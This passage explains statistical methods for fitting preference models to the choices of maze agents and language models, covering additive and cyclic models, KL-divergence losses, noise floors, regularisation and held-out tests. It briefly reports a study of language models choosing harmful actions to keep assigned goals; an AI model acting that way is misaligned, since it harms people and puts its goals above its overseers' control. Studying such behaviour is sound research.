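So far, every object has had its own score. Brown and Young's objects also share colours and shapes, so a more economical model adds up scores for these features:

*s*(red cross) = *f*(red) + *f*(cross)

For four colours and six shapes, the model needs only 10 feature scores instead of 24 object scores. It also predicts the score of an object the agent has never faced, provided that the object's colour and shape have each appeared in other objects.

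The drawback is that the gap between red and blue has to be the same for crosses as for rings. There is also a new ambiguity, because adding 1 to all four colour scores and subtracting 1 from all six shape scores changes no object's score. Only nine of the ten numbers are therefore free, and a raw score of 2 for "cross" and 1 for "red" does not show that the agent values crosses more than redness. Brown and Young avoid this problem by comparing features using the average score of all the objects that have each feature.

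Statisticians built such models long before anyone applied them to trained agents. *Bradley Terry model*, in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics, describes one by A. Springall in which the logarithm of an option's strength is a weighted sum of its measured properties. Fang and colleagues explain that in the reward models developers use to train language models on human preferences, a neural network instead computes the score from the text of the prompt and the reply.

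Adding up a separate score for each feature can misrepresent preferences, as a coffee tasting showed. Bradley and Abdalla El-Helbawy analysed preferences among eight coffees that combined two brew strengths, two roast colours and two brands, with 26 judgements for each of the 28 pairs. An additive model fitted significantly worse than one that allowed pairs of features to interact. The tasters tended to prefer one brand at one brew strength and its rival at the other, so a single score for each brand could not describe their preferences.

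The same thing would happen with an agent that had learnt to seek only red crosses. It would score the red cross high and the red plus, the blue cross and the blue plus all equally low. An additive model cannot do this, because any bonus for red or for crosses also goes to the red plus or the blue cross. Adding a term for the combination "red and cross" solves the problem:

*s*(red cross) = *f*(red) + *f*(cross) + *g*(red, cross)

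Brown and Young's quadratic model has 65 terms, one for every feature, every feature squared and every product of two features. Most of these are redundant for their objects. A feature is either present (1) or absent (0), so its square is the same as the feature itself. No object has two colours or two shapes, so those products are always 0. The remaining 24 products, one for each combination of colour and shape, are enough to reproduce any scores for the 24 objects, so for a single agent the quadratic model is no simpler than giving each object its own score. It can use fewer numbers only if most of its terms are zero, or if many agents share the parameters that determine them.

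To measure how much the additive model loses in practice, Brown and Young fitted both versions directly to each agent's choices and calculated the average KL divergence, where zero is a perfect match. It was 0.092 with 24 object scores per agent and 0.125 with 10 feature scores, compared with 0.368 for a guess that gives all three outcomes equal probability. Feature scores therefore achieve 88% of the improvement over guessing with less than half as many numbers. This is encouraging for coloured shapes, but it is little evidence about options such as a kayak or a fall in global poverty, which have no agreed list of features.

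### Preferences that go in circles

None of these models can represent an agent that usually takes A over B, B over C and C over A. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, designed one that can, originally for human judgements of language models' replies. Their General Preference Model gives each option a list of coordinates instead of a score. In its smallest form there are two, *x* and *y*:

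logit P(A over B) = *x*(A)*y*(B) − *y*(A)*x*(B)

If *y* is 1 for every option, this reduces to *x*(A) − *x*(B), the Bradley–Terry model. But if A is at (1, 0), B at (0, 1) and C at (−1, −1), the logits of A over B, B over C and C over A all equal 1, so the agent's preferences form a cycle in which it chooses each option over the next 73% of the time. On data with such cycles, Zhang and colleagues found that their model was almost always right, while a Bradley–Terry model did no better than guessing.

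With enough coordinates, the model can match any table of pairwise log-odds, but it then no longer summarises the table. For 24 objects, Zhang and colleagues' construction uses 24 coordinates per object, or 576 numbers to describe 276 pairs.

Even the two-coordinate version is hard to interpret. Rotating all the points about the origin leaves every prediction unchanged, so an option's *x* or *y* means nothing on its own. The model also gives no score for how much the agent favours an option overall, and it can fail to represent a clear favourite. Suppose a fourth option, D, is at (*x*, *y*). Its logits against A, B and C are −*y*, *x* and *y* − *x*, which add up to zero, so D cannot win against all three. Extra coordinates can help, but Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) proved in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* that for any fixed number of them, there is some cycle for which the model cannot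 represent an option preferred to all its members.

Their remedy is to keep an ordinary score for each option and add a separate cyclic term:

logit P(A over B) = *s*(A) − *s*(B) + cycle(A, B)

Suppose an agent chooses A over B 88% of the time, B over C 88% and A over C 73%, which correspond to logits of 2, 2 and 1. Averaging each option's logits against all three options, including itself (a logit of 0), gives A, B and C scores of 1, 0 and −1. These scores alone would predict logits of 1, 1 and 2. Subtracting these from the observed logits leaves a cycle of strength 1 that favours A over B, B over C and C over A. The model thus separates the agent's clear ranking from its cyclic tendency.

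This is easier to interpret, but the scores depend on which options are on the list. Removing C widens the gap between A and B from 1 to 2, even though the agent's choices between them have not changed. In a true Bradley–Terry model, removing an option does not change the gaps between the others. The practical benefit may also be small when cycles are rare. Huang and colleagues report a gain of 1.23% on a benchmark of preferences between replies, using the small language model Gemma-2B-it.

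A cycle can also arise from a mixture of consistent rankings. If an agent follows the orders A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B in a third of episodes each, it will choose A over B two-thirds of the time, and likewise B over C and C over A. Fang and colleagues describe mixture models for such data, but warn that they are notoriously difficult to analyse. A cycle may also arise because the model leaves out a feature that affects the choices. In Bradley's experience with food and consumer tests, the simple model usually fitted well, and when it did not, one or more of the products often had a characteristic that the others lacked.

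## Losses and estimation

Fitting a choice model means searching for the scores whose predictions best match the observed counts. A loss is a number that measures the mismatch.

### The likelihood of a set of counts

Suppose an agent faces one pair of objects 100 times and reaches A in 60 episodes, B in 20 and neither in 20. Let *q* stand for the probabilities that the model predicts from some set of scores. If the episodes are independent, the probability of this run of outcomes is *q*(A)⁶⁰ × *q*(B)²⁰ × *q*(neither)²⁰. Statisticians call this the likelihood of the scores, and they usually work with its logarithm because that turns the product into a sum:

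log-likelihood = 60 ln *q*(A) + 20 ln *q*(B) + 20 ln *q*(neither)

For many pairs, the log-likelihoods add up. The maximum-likelihood estimate is the set of scores that makes the total as high as possible.

In this example, scores that predict 60%, 20% and 20% have a log-likelihood of −95.0, and scores that predict one third each have a log-likelihood of −109.9. The difference of 14.8 means the counts are about 2.8 million times as probable under the first prediction.

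### From likelihood to KL divergence

Let *p* be the observed frequencies, here 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. Dividing the log-likelihood by the number of episodes and changing its sign gives the cross-entropy, −Σ *p* ln *q*. Sun and colleagues minimise a sum of such terms, one for each human vote. The cross-entropy is lowest when the prediction equals the observed frequencies, but even then it is not zero. KL divergence subtracts that lowest value, so that a perfect match scores zero:

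KL(*p* ‖ *q*) = Σ *p* ln(*p*/*q*)

The subtracted part depends only on the data, so it has no effect on which scores fit best. If pair *i* has *n*ᵢ trials, then:

−log-likelihood = Σ *n*ᵢ KLᵢ + a constant

Brown and Young minimise the unweighted average of the KL divergence over pairs and agents. Because every pair had 100 episodes, all *n*ᵢ are equal, so the scores that minimise the average also maximise the likelihood. The same holds when they compute the scores from an agent's training pipeline instead of fitting them to each agent separately.

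The two methods give different answers when pairs have unequal numbers of trials. Suppose an additive model must predict the same rate of choosing red over blue whatever shape the two objects share. An agent chooses the red cross over the blue cross in 80 of 100 trials, and the red ring over the blue ring in 5 of 10. Maximum likelihood pools the trials and gives 85/110, or 77%. Minimizing the unweighted average of the KL divergence counts both pairs equally and gives 65%, the mean of 80% and 50%, although the 50% rate is based on only ten trials.

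The number of episodes behind each rate can matter even in Brown and Young's data, because they compute Elo scores from rates that exclude episodes where the agent reached neither goal. If an agent reaches A three times, B once and neither 96 times, the rate for A over B is 75%, the same as if it had reached A 75 times and B 25 times. Unless the fit also accounts for the number of episodes, it gives the four episodes as much weight as the hundred.

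### Why the observed distribution comes first

KL divergence is not symmetric. Putting the observed frequencies first connects it to the likelihood and keeps the loss finite when some outcomes never occur. An outcome with an observed frequency of zero contributes nothing to KL(*p* ‖ *q*), but it puts a zero in the denominator of the reversed divergence, KL(*q* ‖ *p*) = Σ *q* ln(*q*/*p*). Because a softmax gives every outcome some probability, the reversed loss would be infinite for every set of scores if an agent never reached an object in 100 episodes, and researchers would have to alter the counts before fitting the scores.

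Even when no observed frequency is zero, reversing the order changes the fit. Suppose the agent takes the red cross over the blue cross in 99 of 100 trials and the red ring over the blue ring in 50 of 100. With the observed frequencies first, the best single prediction is the average of the two rates, 74.5%. With the prediction first, it is 91%, which comes from averaging their log-odds. A single near-unanimous pair would therefore have a large effect on the scores.

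The order of the arguments in the Kullback-Leibler divergence matters little when the prediction is close to the data. *Nearly Minimax Discrete Distribution Estimation in Kullback-Leibler Divergence with High Probability* (2025) proves that, for the true distribution, the reversed divergence behaves the same as the usual one in large samples.

### Other measures of fit

Brown and Young also report three other measures. For *K* possible outcomes, they define the first two as follows:

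- Total variation distance is ½ Σ |*p* − *q*|. It equals the largest error in the predicted probability of any event, such as "the agent reaches A" or "the agent reaches some object".
- The Brier score is (1/*K*) Σ (*p* − *q*)², the mean squared error.

For the observed frequencies 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 and a uniform prediction, the calculations are:

- KL = 0.6 ln(0.6 × 3) + 2 × 0.2 ln(0.2 × 3) ≈ 0.148
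- Total variation = ½ (0.267 + 0.133 + 0.133) ≈ 0.267
- Brier = ⅓ (0.071 + 0.018 + 0.018) ≈ 0.036

Many definitions of the Brier score leave out the 1/*K*, which would make the last figure 0.107. Forecasters also usually compare each prediction with a single outcome instead of a frequency. Scored that way, even a perfect forecast of 60%, 20% and 20% would average 0.187 with the 1/*K* included, so Brown and Young's Brier scores are not comparable with those in weather forecasting.

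The measures can disagree about which prediction is better. KL divergence rises without limit as the predicted probability of something that did happen approaches zero, while the other two barely change:

| Prediction for A, B and neither | KL | Total variation | Brier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3333, 0.3333, 0.3333 | 0.148 | 0.267 | 0.036 |
| 0.79, 0.20, 0.01 | 0.434 | 0.190 | 0.024 |
| 0.7999, 0.20, 0.0001 | 1.348 | 0.200 | 0.027 |

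The uniform prediction is the best of the three predictions by KL divergence and the worst by the other two measures. The right measure for a study depends on how serious a mistake it would be to treat a real possibility as almost impossible.

Brown and Young calculate each measure twice, first for all three outcomes and then for A and B alone, leaving out the null option and rescaling the other two probabilities. The two versions are not on the same scale. In the example, leaving out the null option lowers the KL divergence from 0.148 to 0.131 but raises the Brier score from 0.036 to 0.063.

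Their fourth measure, directional accuracy, is the share of pairs for which the model correctly predicts which object the agent reached more often. They exclude pairs in which the two rescaled rates differ by less than 10 percentage points, so a 55–45 split counts but a 54–46 split does not. A uniform prediction has a directional accuracy of 0%, not 50%, because it never ranks one object above the other.

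The threshold removes only some of the ties. An agent with no preference will produce a split of 55–45 or wider in about 37% of sets of 100 trials. If 60 of the 100 episodes end at neither object, the split among the other 40 will pass the threshold about 64% of the time. Models can't do better than chance on these pairs, so they can't reach 100% directional accuracy for an agent that is indifferent between many objects. Directional accuracy also ignores the size of an error, since a prediction of 51% counts as correct for a pair that splits 99 to 1.

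### The noise floor

Even a model that knew the true probabilities would not have a loss of zero, because observed frequencies vary by chance. Call the true probabilities *t*. When *p* is close to *t*, a second-order expansion gives:

KL(*p* ‖ *t*) ≈ ½ Σ (*p* − *t*)²/*t*

The expected value of (*p* − *t*)² over *n* trials is *t*(1 − *t*)/*n*. Substituting this cancels the *t* in the denominator and leaves ½ Σ (1 − *t*)/*n*. The *K* true probabilities add up to 1, so:

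expected KL ≈ (*K* − 1)/(2*n*)

With three outcomes and 100 episodes, the noise floor is about 0.01. With two outcomes and 20 answers, as for most pairs of described outcomes in Mazeika and colleagues' study, it is about 0.025. A loss of 0.03 would therefore be three times the floor in the first case but almost perfect in the second.

Agrawal (2019), in *Finite-Sample Concentration of the Multinomial in Relative Entropy*, proves that the formula becomes exact as the number of trials grows, if no true probability is zero. For a fixed number of trials, Mardia, Jiao and colleagues (2018), in *Concentration Inequalities for the Empirical Distribution of Discrete Distributions*, give an upper limit of ln(1 + (*K* − 1)/*n*). This is 0.0198 for three outcomes and 100 episodes, so the true floor is at most about twice the approximate one.

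The approximation is less accurate when a probability is close to 0 or 1. With two outcomes and 100 trials, the formula gives 0.005. The exact figure is 0.0057 if one outcome has a true probability of 1%, but 0.0024 if it has a probability of 0.1%, because the rare outcome then usually never occurs in the 100 trials. Many of a maze agent's pairs may have probabilities this extreme.

Fitting scores to the same data lowers the loss because the scores fit some of the noise, but the effect is small with 24 scores and 276 pairs. The average loss for Brown and Young's object scores is 0.092, about nine times the floor, so most of it must come from something other than the limited number of episodes.

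### Scores that run off to infinity

At the maximum of the likelihood, the model's expected number of choices for each option equals the agent's actual number. *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons* (Newman, 2022) derives this condition for the Bradley–Terry model. No formula gives the options' scores directly when there are more than a few options, so a program starts from a guess and improves it step by step. Newman's method reaches the same scores as Zermelo's original procedure, in some cases more than a hundred times faster.

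The condition also explains how estimation can fail. If the agent chooses an option every time it appears, the fitted probability of that choice must be exactly 1, which requires an infinite score. An option the agent never chooses gets a score of minus infinity. Glickman (2026), in *Regularization in Paired Comparison Models via Pseudo-Games and Phantom Players*, gives the example of a player who wins all five games against an opponent. An infinite gap between their scores maximizes the likelihood, but five games do not justify predicting that the opponent will never win.

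Groups of options can cause the same problem. If an agent always takes any red object over any blue one, the estimated gap between the groups is infinite, even if its choices within each group are mixed. One can check for this by drawing an arrow from A to B whenever the agent has chosen A over B at least once. Finite scores exist only if the arrows lead from every option to every other, directly or through other options. *Ranking in the generalized Bradley-Terry models when the strong connection condition fails* (2014) notes that Thurstone's model can fail in the same way, so changing the choice model does not help.

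One remedy is a ridge penalty, which discourages extreme scores by subtracting λ Σ *s*² from the log-likelihood. A larger λ pulls all the scores closer to zero. The penalty is equivalent to assuming, before seeing any data, that the scores follow a normal distribution centered on zero. Sun and colleagues use a ridge penalty for their leaderboard.

Glickman describes two alternatives that are easier to interpret because they add imaginary results to the data:

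- Pseudo-games give both options in every pair a small number δ of extra wins. To choose δ, researchers can decide what a single win should imply. If one win in one trial should lead to a prediction of 75%, δ is 0.5, and five wins out of five then lead to a prediction of 5.5/6, or 92%.
- A phantom player has a score of zero, and every option gets one imaginary win and one imaginary loss against it, with an adjustable weight. At full weight, five wins out of five lead to scores of 1.10 and −1.10 and a prediction of 90%.

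After Glickman tuned both methods, they closely reproduced the ridge estimates on the 2,430 games of the 2025 Major League Baseball season. The choice of method may matter little when data are plentiful and results are mixed.

The strength of the penalty matters much more for an option that never loses. With a δ of 0.5, a record of 100 wins to 0 gives a gap of 5.3, or about 920 Elo points. With a δ of 1/98, which gives a predicted win rate of 99% after a single win, the gap is 9.2, or about 1,600 points. Yet the predicted win rates for the 100-to-0 record are almost the same, at 99.5% and 99.99%. The size of such a score therefore mostly reflects the researchers' choice of penalty. An extreme score can also distort a feature's average, since one object with such a score may outweigh several ordinary ones.

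### Options that never meet

Suppose researchers compare a kayak only with a horse, and a fall in global poverty only with an asteroid impact. Adding 5 to the scores of both the kayak and the horse doesn't change any prediction, so the researchers cannot place the two pairs on one scale from the data alone. A ridge penalty would still produce four scores, but the gap between the pairs would come entirely from the penalty.

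The solution is to choose comparisons that link all the options, directly or through others. Mazeika and colleagues start from a random regular graph, which is almost certain to be connected if every outcome is compared with at least three others. Brown and Young's agents face every pair. The null option also links the objects, much as Glickman's phantom player does, but the null option's wins and losses are real observations.

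### Updating one trial at a time

Chess federations do not refit every player's rating after each game. They use a sequential rule, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives in this form:

new rating of A = old rating of A + step × (result − predicted probability that A wins)

The result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. B's rating changes by the same amount as A's, in the opposite direction. An unexpected win changes the ratings more than an expected one.

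The final ratings depend on the order of the trials. Suppose A and B both start at 1500, the step is 32, and each wins once. If A wins first, it rises to 1516, then loses 17.5 points because it is now the favourite, and ends about 3 points below B. If B wins first, A ends about 3 points above B. Giving later results more weight makes sense for chess players, whose strength changes over time, but an agent no longer changes once its training has ended, so its later trials are no more informative than its earlier ones.

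The step size also affects the result. Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between language models' replies, has used a step of 4. With that step, two options that start with equal ratings but have a true gap of 400 points would be about 200 points apart on average after 100 trials. With a larger step, the ratings approach the true gap faster but fluctuate more with each new result.

*Auto-Research Arena* (2026) averages the final ratings over 4,000 random orders to deal with order dependence, but the ratings still depend on the step size. Joint maximum likelihood fits all the trials at once, so its estimates depend on neither. *am-ELO* (2025) recommends it for this reason and notes that the estimate is unique once one score is fixed, although this still requires data that allow finite scores. Brown and Young name the Elo algorithm as their fitting method, but a joint fit could produce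 scores on the same scale.

### What a win-or-lose record loses

Reducing all the trials for a pair of goals to a single winner discards information. Splits of 55–45 and 99–1 become identical, and when the agent is indifferent between the two goals, chance decides the winner. Recording each trial as a win or a loss preserves the information, because adding up the trials recovers the counts.

A record of only the majority winner in each pair can still rank the options, but it gives little information about the distances between them. Suppose an agent follows the Bradley–Terry model perfectly, with a different score for each of 24 objects. If every majority result matches the scores, each object beats all those ranked below it, and fitting the model to these results makes every gap between scores infinite. Fitting it to the agent's choice frequencies instead would recover the gaps.

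Keeping the frequencies also matters when researchers train a model on preferences. Mazeika and colleagues simulated a citizens' assembly in which six citizens voted on each pair of outcomes, then trained a language model on the vote shares with a cross-entropy loss. For a 4 to 2 vote, this loss is lowest when the model chooses the more popular outcome with 67% probability. If the target were only the winner, the loss would keep falling as that probability approached 100%.

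A win-or-lose record would also hide changes in how strongly a model prefers things. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, measured this strength as the average of |2*P* − 1| over pairs of items, where *P* is the fitted probability of choosing the first item. The average is 0 for a model that is always indifferent and 1 for a model that always makes the same choice in any given pair. After they trained Alibaba's Qwen3-14B on invented documents designed to change its behaviour, the average fell from 0.65 to 0.33, which means the model went from choosing the favoured item about 83% of the time to about 67%. A list of winners would not have shown this change if the favourite in every pair had stayed the same.

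## Testing the fit on unseen choices

A model fits the choices used to estimate its scores better than it predicts new ones, because the scores reflect chance results as well as real preferences. In *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, Jaipersaud and Creager (2026) took all 91 pairs of 14 goals and asked Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open language model from Alibaba, which goal in each pair would be worse to lose. One score per goal reproduced the direction of 99% of the answers. When they withheld some pairs from the fit, the scores correctly predicted 92.7% of the withheld answers.

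### What researchers can withhold

Success on held-out data means something different depending on what the researchers withheld.

| Withheld from the fit | What the model must predict | What success would show |
|---|---|---|
| Further trials of the same pairs | The same choice rates again | The rates are stable |
| Pairs | A choice between two options that appear in other pairs | The choices follow a common order |
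| Options | Choices that involve a new option | The agent responds to features that options share |
| Agents | The choices of an agent that supplied no data | Similar training produces similar preferences |
| Kinds of training | The choices of agents trained in a new way | The model captures how training shapes preferences |
| Contexts | Choices in new kinds of maze or with new wordings | The preferences do not depend on one test format |

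A separate score for each option can predict new trials and new pairs of those options, but only scores based on features can predict choices that involve a new option. Predicting a new agent's choices also requires a rule that derives the agent's scores from its training. Brown and Young test their rule on held-out training pipelines.

A second experiment by Jaipersaud and Creager shows the difference between withholding single results and withholding whole options. They scored 22 harmful actions by severity, using the same method as for the goals, then gave the model 252 dilemmas that paired each of the 14 goals with 18 of the harms. In each dilemma, the model could keep its goal only by doing the harm. They predicted the log-odds of the model choosing the harm with a formula that adds a multiple of the goal's score and subtracts a multiple of the harm's score.

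The formula explained 55.8% of the variation among dilemmas withheld one at a time. It explained almost as much when every dilemma about one goal (54.4%) or one harm (55.7%) was withheld. It could make these predictions because the scores came from separate questions. A model with a separate adjustable effect for each goal and harm explained 81.0% of the variation among dilemmas withheld one at a time, but it could not predict anything about a new goal.

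### Unseen pairs of maze objects

Brown and Young tested object scores on held-out pairs. They divided each agent's 276 pairs into four groups of 69, fitted the scores to three groups and predicted the fourth, then repeated this until they had predicted every group. Each object appeared in about 17 of the pairs used for a fit, on average, so the test pairs contained no objects that were new to the fit.

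| Measure | Scores on held-out pairs | Predicting 50–50 for every pair |
|---|---|---|
| Directional accuracy | 89.73% | No direction predicted |
| KL divergence | 0.0511 | 0.1423 |
| Total variation distance | 0.0922 | 0.2107 |
| Brier score | 0.0339 | 0.1270 |

The standard error of the directional accuracy across agents is 0.18 percentage points. If each agent had picked a favourite at random in every pair, the scores would have been right about half the time.

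Training doesn't force the agents to be this consistent. The agents trained without distractors never had to choose between two objects, and each of the others met at most two of the 276 pairs in training. A policy could therefore earn full reward in training and still follow a different rule for every test pair. Of the 2²⁷⁶ ways to pick a winner in every pair, only about 2⁷⁹ are consistent with a ranking of the 24 objects.

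The preference order may come from the network's design. The agents use a convolutional network, which applies the same learnt filters to every part of the picture, so an object may produce much the same response whichever object it is paired with. If the agent moves towards the stronger response, its choices will roughly follow one score per object. The results on held-out pairs fit this explanation, but they are not direct evidence of how the network works.

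Directional accuracy tests only the ranking, but the Bradley–Terry formula also predicts how often an agent chooses each object. The predicted rates fit well but not exactly. They are off by 9.2 percentage points on average. Chance alone would produce an average error of about 4 points if an agent divided 100 episodes evenly between two objects, and less if it had a clear favourite. The KL divergence is about ten times the noise floor, which is 0.005 for two outcomes and 100 episodes. If only 40 episodes per pair had ended at an object, the floor would be 0.0125, and the divergence would still be about four times as large.

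The reported Brier score of 0.0339 is inconsistent with Brown and Young's definition, which divides the sum of squared errors by the number of outcomes. With two outcomes, a score defined this way equals the square of the total variation distance, and KL divergence is always at least twice that square. The KL divergence would therefore have to be at least 0.0678, but the reported value is 0.0511. The figures are consistent if the score is the sum of squared errors without the division. The root-mean-square error is then about 13 percentage points, well above the average error of 9.2, so some pairs must have much larger errors than others.

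### What the scores leave unexplained

The held-out test predicts only how episodes divide between the two objects. Brown and Young's direct fits to each agent's full results cover all three outcomes, but with nothing held out:

| Model | Numbers fitted | KL divergence, three outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| One score per agent and object | 7,152 | 0.0921 |
| One score per agent and feature | 2,980 | 0.1247 |
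| Equal probability for each outcome | 0 | 0.3679 |

They call the first two figures lower bounds. No method that gives each object a score can do better than 0.0921 on these data, and no method that adds up feature scores can do better than 0.1247.

The 0.0921 is not comparable with the 0.0511 from held-out pairs, because one is a three-way loss and the other a two-way loss. Uniform guessing costs 0.3679 on the first scale and 0.1423 on the second. The two scales are related, however, since the three-way loss is the sum of two parts:

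three-way KL = KL for "an object or neither" + (share of episodes that reach an object) × two-way KL

For the earlier example of 60 episodes at A, 20 at B and 20 at neither, uniform guessing gives 0.044 + 0.8 × 0.131, or 0.148.

The loss of 0.0921 exceeds the noise floor by about 0.08, which suggests that the agents' choices depart from the model. For comparison, predicting 50–50 for an agent that splits 70–30 gives a loss of 0.082. The loss is still three quarters lower than with uniform guessing, so the scores are a useful summary of the agents' choices, but more episodes would not eliminate the remaining error.

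Much of that error seems to concern the null option, where the agent reaches neither object. The scores fitted for the held-out test have a two-way loss of 0.0511, so errors about which object the agent reaches can add at most 0.0511 to their three-way loss. That three-way loss should be at least 0.0921, so errors about how often the agent reaches neither object should contribute at least 0.041.

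The softmax predicts fewer null outcomes when both objects are attractive, so it is likely to get their frequency wrong if an agent gets stuck equally often whatever objects the maze contains. Errors in the predicted split between the two objects need another explanation. For example, the agent may choose by colour in some pairs and by shape in others.

### Unseen choices by language models

Mazeika and colleagues found that more capable language models had firmer preferences and that their choices among three outcomes formed fewer cycles. They measured capability by accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. For the largest models, the probability of a cycle among three randomly drawn outcomes was below 1%, compared with 25% for a model that answers at random. The fitted scores also predicted more accurately, for more capable models, which outcome in a test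 pair the model would choose more often.

These trends are not independent. Consider a Boltzmann-rational model and three outcomes whose scores are spaced 1 apart. If we sample one choice for each pair, the three choices form a cycle about 13% of the time by chance. With scores spaced 4 apart, they do so less than 0.1% of the time. A model can therefore produce fewer cycles because its preferences have become stronger, even if their underlying order is no more consistent.

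Predictive accuracy has the same problem. If a model's true choice rate for a pair is 55%, the less favoured outcome will win a majority of 20 answers about a quarter of the time, and in those cases even the true scores would give the wrong prediction. This almost never happens when the true rate is 95%. Mazeika and colleagues show that the choices of capable models are easier to summarise with scores, but finding out how far this is because the choices are better ordered, rather than just more decisive, would require comparing each model's loss with its own noise floor.

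Fits to later models also predict held-out choices well. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted Thurstone's model to the choices of seven language models in four domains. They required the fitted scores to predict at least 85% of held-out choices. All 28 fits met this threshold, with accuracies from 88.9% to 100% and a mean of 94.4%. They then tested whether preferred outcomes motivate better writing, and found that they did not.

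Accuracy varied more between domains than between models. It averaged 98.6% for choices about saving the lives of followers of different religions, 93.7% for animal species, 93.4% for nationalities and 92.1% for political policies. In the first three domains, each option stated a number of lives saved. A model that tended to choose the larger number would be fairly predictable there, so the policies are probably the harder test. Qwen3.5 9B averaged 93.6% across the domains, about the same as the far larger DeepSeek V3.2 at 93.4%.

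In Jaipersaud and Creager's study, accuracy on held-out pairs was 96.0% for harms and lower for goals. They read the model's probabilities for the answers "A" and "B" instead of sampling answers, so sampling noise did not affect the result. The ranking barely changed when they left out any one of five question wordings or reversed the order of the options, with a rank correlation of at least 0.96.

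These percentages do not show that language models are more coherent than maze agents. Brown and Young leave out near-ties, which raises accuracy. Choices are also easier to predict when many of the options are widely separated, as they are in this list, which runs from ten-minute delays to a hundred deaths.

### Ladders of graded outcomes

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, designed a harder test. They object that fitting a utility function to choices from a fixed list is weak evidence of coherent values, which should also extend to new cases. If a model prefers A to B, it should normally also prefer an improved version of A to B. They tested this as follows:

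1. They selected outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' list that had a property which could vary in degree. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote three worse and three better versions of each, which produced 146 ladders of seven rungs.
2. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 checked the ladders. It had to choose the better rung in at least 95% of comparisons within a ladder and put all seven rungs in the right order. A third check looked for steps that changed something other than the intended property. In total, 100 ladders survived.
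3. They compared every rung with the same 30 unrelated statements, asking each question ten times in each order.
4. For each ladder and statement, they plotted how often the model chose the ladder's outcome at each of the seven rungs. This gave 3,000 curves per model.

A curve passes the main test, called strict monotonicity, if it never falls from one rung to the next. Ajayi and colleagues give the example of a curve that climbs from 10% to 90% overall but fails because it slips from 50% to 48% at the fifth rung.

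The models nearly always recognised the better rung when they compared two rungs directly, but many of their curves failed:

| Model | Reasoning | Better rung chosen | Curves that never fall | Curves with a significant rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | Off | 95.8% | 25.3% | 86.1% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | On | 98.5% | 58.2% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | Off | 98.4% | 54.1% | 82.3% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | On | 99.2% | 74.3% | 70.0% |
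| GPT-5.4 | Off | 99.0% | 41.3% | 77.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | On | 99.4% | 58.6% | 66.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Off | 98.8% | 76.0% | 63.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | On | 98.2% | 80.1% | 58.0% |

On average across the 16 model configurations, 59.5% of curves never fell. Ajayi and colleagues conclude that earlier work overstated how coherent these models are.

Other measures in the same study give more favorable results for the models. One is how much of the variation in the seven observed rates is explained by the closest-fitting curve that steadily rises or steadily falls. It averaged 93%, but curves that go the wrong way can also score highly. The Jonckheere–Terpstra test for an overall rise was significant for 77.2% of curves.

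They also tested the fit on held-out data. For each ladder, they used 80% of the rung–statement pairs to fit a model with one slope for the rung and a separate level for each comparison statement. On the remaining pairs, they measured how well the fitted model separated trials in which the language model chose the ladder's outcome from trials in which it did not. The average score was 0.918, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.664 after they shuffled the rungs. The rung significantly improved prediction for 95.1% of the combinations of ladder and language model. The language models clearly respond to improvements in an outcome, but not reliably at every step.

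### How both results can be true

Each curve has six steps and fails if it falls at any of them. If each step had an independent one-in-twelve chance of a fall, about 59% of curves would pass, which is close to the observed average. Swapping two neighbouring rungs would still leave 20 of a ladder's 21 pairs in the right order, an accuracy of 95%.

The two tests also involve different kinds of comparison. Two rungs of one ladder differ in only one property, and the better rung is usually obvious. Comparing a rung with an unrelated statement requires the model to weigh different kinds of things. A model might always prefer a sound kayak to a leaky one, yet choose the leaky kayak over a horse and the horse over the sound kayak. No set of scores can reproduce this cycle.

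Such cycles need not be common among random outcomes. Suppose the log-odds of each choice equal the difference in scores plus a small quirk specific to that pair, typically about 0.3. The quirk will rarely reverse a choice between outcomes 3 apart, so scores will predict most random pairs correctly. But if two rungs are only 0.2 apart, quirks can easily lead the agent to choose a statement of similar value over the higher rung, yet choose the lower rung over that statement. Ladders contain many such close comparisons, while a random set of three outcomes usually does not. The scores could therefore give a reliable broad ranking without reliably ordering outcomes that are close together.

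Ajayi and colleagues used a temperature of 0, which makes small reversals look large. If the log-odds fall from 0.1 to −0.1, the choice rate falls from 52% to 48% at a temperature of 1, but from 100% to 0% at a temperature of 0. But using a temperature of 0 also means that few of the failures are likely to be sampling noise. At a temperature of 1, with 20 answers per rung, a model whose true rates rose evenly from 10% to 90% would fail the strict test by chance more than half the time.

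Some failures may come from the ladders themselves. In the check for unintended changes, only 9 of the 146 ladders had six clearly clean steps, 22 failed, and 115 were inconclusive. Ajayi and colleagues kept the inconclusive ones as candidates because they wanted strong evidence before removing a ladder. They acknowledge that models may be unable to tell some neighbouring rungs apart. The ladders are also spread unevenly over topics. Religion was among the least coherent categories, but it contained only one ladder.

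Passing the test is not always a sign of coherence either. If a model chooses the comparison statement over all seven rungs, its curve is flat at zero and passes because it never falls. With reasoning on, 80.1% of Claude Opus 4.6's curves never fell, but only 58.0% rose significantly, so at least 22% passed without a detectable rise. By contrast, at least 61% of GPT-5.4 Nano's curves without reasoning rose significantly but fell at some point.

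This complicates the finding that reasoning makes models more coherent. In all three sizes of GPT-5.4, reasoning increased the share of curves that never fell but reduced the share that rose significantly, so some of the gain may come from flatter curves. Flatness cannot explain all of the gain for Nano, because at least 35% of its curves rose significantly and never fell with reasoning, compared with at most 25.3% without. For the two larger models, the figures are not enough to tell whether flatness explains the whole gain. Reasoning also did not help every model. Zhipu's GLM-4.5 scored 70.7% on the strict test with reasoning, down from 79.5% without it.

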